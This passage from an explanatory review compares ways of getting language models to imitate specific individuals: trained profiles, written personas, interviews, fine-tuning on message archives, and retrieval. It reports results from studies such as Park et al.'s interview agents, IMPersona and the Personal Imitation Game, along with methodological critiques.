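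The summarising model also sees the new post, so it may learn to analyse the post itself. A statement such as "skeptical of the current system" could come from the post alone. Even when the system picked the history items at random, the trained profile raised the larger Llama model's F1 from 0.328 without a profile to 0.430. A profile written from the same post and another person's history would show how much of the gain depends on knowing the author, but the main comparisons did not include one.

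Developers also need many known outcomes to train such a system. The researchers trained theirs on 1,341 posts, and scoring the history items required processing about 1.4 billion word fragments. A developer wouldn't need hundreds of Ruth's past decisions, because the training data can be records of similar decisions by other people. But each kind of decision and each predictor would probably need a new round of training.

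### A written persona compared with its source

An untrained persona did less well in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The same small model, Qwen3-4B, had to imitate people on four benchmarks using a standard prompt, a persona written from the user's history, or examples of the user's earlier comments.

| Task | Standard prompt | Written persona | Earlier comments |
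|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a reply to a political post (match with the real reply, out of 100) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Judging how well a text represents the user's view (correlation) | 0.539 | 0.529 | 0.552 |
| Choosing the reply a user preferred, PRISM | 62.4% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| Choosing the reply a user preferred, CAD | 38.9% | 40.4% | 42.9% |

The earlier comments worked better than the persona on all four tasks, and on two of them the persona did worse than the standard prompt. The differences are small, and the persona was a description in words rather than a set of trait scores, but the results are consistent with the information argument for cases where the model can use the original text.

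These results seem to conflict with the persuasion study, where raw history often hurt. One likely reason is that the persuasion study trained its profiles for the task. Its general summaries, which are closer to the persona tested here, also did badly in several comparisons. The models and the kinds of history differed too, so neither study shows that raw text or a profile is always better.

Zhao and colleagues also tried improving the model that reads the profile instead of the profile itself. They trained the same small model to forecast prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, by reasoning about how different groups would react to the news. The training included no data about the individuals in the four benchmarks, but the model's accuracy on the CAD task rose from 38.9% to 42.2%, more than twice the gain from the written persona. Its score for writing political replies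 rose from 2.4 to 3.4.

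## Do a person's own words and records carry more than a trait profile?

Interviews and message archives contain facts, opinions, memories and habits of phrase that five trait scores leave out. You can't tell from Ruth's extraversion score of 2.67 that she voted against the last rise in the plot fee, or that she ends her messages with "ta". Imitations built from interviews and messages predict survey answers better than demographic details do, and they sometimes fool friends in a short chat. But none of the experiments below compared this material with the same people's trait scores alone, so how much better it works than a trait profile is unknown.

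### Interviews and survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared five kinds of information about the same people in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, an earlier version of their study of 1,052 American adults. In the two-hour interviews, an AI interviewer asked people for their life stories and their views on current issues, then followed up on their answers. The questions came from an older project, so the researchers had not tailored them to the tests. One answer can contain several facts. The paper's example, "Since my back injury, I can only work part-time", covers health, employment and prospects.

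GPT-4o received the whole transcript, plus notes it had written earlier from the viewpoint of a psychologist, an economist, a political scientist or a demographer. It then reasoned step by step to an answer. The table gives the results as a share of people's own consistency over two weeks. The survey column uses accuracy, and the Big Five column uses correlations within each person. High correlations are easier to get within each person than across people.

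| What the model received | Survey answers | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Answers to other questionnaire items | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| The interview | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| The interview and the questionnaire answers | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The paragraph people wrote about their own background and personality is the closest thing here to a trait profile. It helped the model predict personality but not survey answers, for which four demographic details, including political ideology, worked slightly better.

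Language models predicted people's survey answers about as well from their other questionnaire answers as from an interview, so the information doesn't have to come from a conversation. The questionnaire answers included Big Five items, but no prompt contained only those, so their separate contribution is unknown.

The wording of the interviews seems to matter little for this task. In the first version of the study, full interviews scored 0.85 on the survey, and bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but dropped the person's phrasing, scored 0.83. Transcripts with a random 80% removed still scored 0.79.

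Combining sources helps more in the current version. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reports that interviews and survey answers together reached 72.8% accuracy. That closes the following share of the gap between choosing the most common answer and people's own retests:

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

compared with 0.50 for interviews alone. The gains were weaker for choices that involved real money.

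According to the same review, a model that finds a test answer in the interview is looking it up rather than predicting it. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions for this reason. But a developer may be happy for Ruth's twin to look up her view of the plot fee.

Critics mostly object to what the study measured. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the study the strongest evidence so far on fidelity to a person, but notes that it compares recorded answers and doesn't test whether people close to the participants could tell the difference. The paper also puts the interview's advantage over demographic details at about 15 points, based on the study's early figures, while the table above shows nine.

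*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that interviews elicit traits rather than decision policies, the rules by which someone chooses. For example, someone may tell an interviewer that she is careful with money without revealing how large a discount would make her buy a lawnmower today. The paper cites a study in which agents built from interviews were imprecise about individuals in product searches. It also cites studies in which personas drawn from digital traces or years of public comments did better. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, said in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person.

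### An interview designed around traits

In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried a shorter interview, the Personality Structured Interview. It has 32 questions and took 357 students and working adults about 34 minutes on average. It asks people to describe a moment when art inspired them, for example, because a reworded questionnaire item such as "Do you value artistic experiences?" tends to produce a yes or a no. A model then read each person's answers and filled in Soto and John's 60-item questionnaire as that person.

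Across seven models, the average correlation with self-reports ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. In an earlier trial of the questions, doctoral students who read the transcripts agreed with self-reports at only 0.36. With GPT-4o, the short interview produced higher correlations than Park and colleagues' two-hour interview on three of the five traits, and lower ones on conscientiousness (0.46 versus 0.52) and neuroticism (0.63 versus 0.68). Because the two studies used different people and questionnaires, these results suggest only that about half an hour of relevant questions can do roughly as well as two hours of general ones.

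The 60-item questionnaire gives the five trait scores directly, so the interview is worth doing only if people's answers help a model predict something else. Wang and colleagues tested this with people's own reports of going beyond their duties at work and of harming their employer or colleagues. Except for openness, the simulated links between traits and behaviour mostly ran in the same direction as the human ones, but they were often too strong. The analysis compared correlations across the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the model correctly predicted which people were helpful.

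The interviews' clearest advantage was in simulating how much people differ from one another. The researchers calculated the spread of answers to each item among 1,559 other people and among the simulated people, then correlated the two sets of spreads. A high correlation means that the simulated people disagree most about the same things as real people. Simulations based on the interviews did much better on this measure than those based on short invented personas or on Serapio-García and colleagues' adjectives. But the measure doesn't reflect the overall size of the spreads, so simulated people who varied exactly half as much as real ones on every item would get a perfect score. The comparison also favoured the interviews because they came from real people and the other profiles did not. It would have been fairer to compare the interviews with the same 357 people's measured trait scores.

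### Chats with people who know the person

Questionnaires can't show whether an imitation sounds like someone. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person, then decide which it was. The AI imitated 12 different people. Some chats began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday.

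The most successful imitations came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned on each person's message history. They also gave it a memory, which worked as follows:

1. A language model summarised old conversations as separate memories.
2. It merged related memories into larger ones, and those into general themes.
3. During a chat, another model looked through the themes, opened the relevant ones and passed up to seven memories to the imitator.

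The commercial models had the same kind of memory but no fine-tuning. For style, they had one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The ratings in the table run from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sample chat and memory | 5% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sample chat and memory | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
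| Llama, 500 training examples and memory | 25% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, full history, no memory | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, full history and memory | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

The real people convinced their acquaintances only 71% of the time, so the 44% success rate should be compared with 71% rather than 100%. The commercial models were recognizable as imitations because they were too polished and too enthusiastic.

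Fine-tuning had a clear advantage, but part of it may have come from using more text. The best Llama models were trained on a whole message history, while Claude was given at most a few dozen messages as a guide to style. When Llama was fine-tuned on only 500 examples, it did no better than Claude. A current model with thousands of messages in its prompt would be a fairer comparison.

Memory seems to have helped on personal topics and hurt slightly on general ones, where the model sometimes forced remembered details into the conversation. These differences are uncertain. The overall gain was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% range of about −11 to 15 based on the reported standard errors.

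Judges caught the imitations most reliably by asking about things an archive doesn't contain, such as where the person was at that moment or what they thought of a recent Super Bowl show. Judges who texted with the person more often tended to be better at spotting imitations. Closeness to the person did not predict success, and some friends and siblings who rarely texted with them were easy to fool.

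### Style from training, opinions from retrieval

The alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval, where a search program finds relevant old messages and adds them to the prompt. If someone asks Ruth's twin about the plot fee, retrieval may find the message where Ruth complained about it. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably answer in her style but might invent her opinion.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared the methods more directly by using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, throughout. One volunteer supplied 72,652 private messages spanning about ten years. The test had 60 prompts, half everyday conversation and half about opinions and preferences. For each prompt, seven friends ranked the volunteer's real reply and five imitations by how likely each seemed to be the real one.

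The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the imitations to the real replies. Strangers can judge whether a reply sounds human, but not whether it sounds like the volunteer.

| Comparison by friends | How often the first method ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning over retrieval | 61% |
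| Fine-tuning with retrieval over retrieval alone | 69% |
| Fine-tuning with retrieval over fine-tuning alone | 61% |

Fine-tuning mainly helped with everyday conversation, where brevity and tone matter, while retrieval and a related memory system helped more with opinions. When asked to choose between big and small cities, the volunteer picked big ones. The fine-tuned model's answer was that both had their appeal, followed by the same question in return. With memory added, its answer was that small cities were too slow, which the friends ranked highest among the imitations.

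Both studies therefore found that fine-tuning helped more than supplying old messages or memories, and that doing both worked best. Adding old messages or memories to a fine-tuned model made a clear difference in Guo and colleagues' study but hardly any in Shi and colleagues'. One possible reason is that half of Guo and colleagues' prompts asked about preferences that old messages could reveal. Another is that an irrelevant memory may do more damage in a live chat than in a single reply. The later study also had only one volunteer, so its result may reflect how much that person happened to write about their opinions.

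With fine-tuning and memory, the imitations shared more wording with the real replies as the archive grew to about eight years. Beyond that, the overlap levelled off and then fell slightly. Older messages may contain habits and views that the volunteer had since dropped. This part of the experiment measured only shared wording, and friends did not judge the imitations.

### Trait scores in a prompt full of messages

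The Personal Imitation Game, by Wellyanto and colleagues, is the only one of these chat experiments that gave the model trait scores. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with both the target, whom the judge knows, and a player impersonating the target. They discuss a task such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. When all the players were human, judges identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing.

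The researchers then built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro without any fine-tuning. Each prompt contained about 31,000 tokens (word fragments):

| Part of the prompt | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Old messages found by retrieval | 25,000 |
| Autobiography | 3,300 |
| Instructions | 1,500 |
| Notes on the author's writing style | 600 |
| Personality scores | 400 |
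| State of the game | 130 |

In ten rounds, the system and one of the author's friends each tried to impersonate him. The judges, who were also his friends, chose the system in seven. In 20 other rounds, the system played against the author himself, and the judges correctly chose him in 13.

Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If judges really could pick the author 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The second comparison was also flawed because the judges had already read the system's messages in an earlier round, and the author was typing in two chats at once while each copy of the system had only one.

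The personality scores made up little more than 1% of the prompt. They came from a 120-item questionnaire that the author had filled in, so the experiment didn't test traits inferred from his messages. It also didn't isolate the effect of measured traits, because the system always had the scores. Wellyanto and colleagues had the impression that the scores "seemed least useful for fine-grained steering" and mainly offset the model's default politeness. The systems in the other two chat experiments fooled some acquaintances without any trait scores.

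To isolate the effect of the personality scores, the same system would have to imitate the author with the author's own scores, with someone else's and with none, and be judged by new people each time.

Traits do matter to judges. In the human games, most groups mentioned signs of conscientiousness and extraversion, along with word choice and habits such as typos and emojis. The AI system reproduced broad traits but missed finer ones. One friend said that the author would have been more proactive, and another said that he would have pushed back when insulted. The personality scores may not have caused this, because the prompt also included an instruction to stay on topic, which could have discouraged arguments.

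The system copied the author's style too heavily, with so many emojis and repeated phrases that some friends noticed. It also made little use of the facts it had. One judge recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system was given the same exchange but didn't use it.

The author's manner in the archive also changed considerably with whom he was writing to. An early prototype that used only his WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved. Another that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. His five trait scores would be the same in both cases. The final system used messages from six platforms, involving 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented, and it didn't adjust for the recipient.
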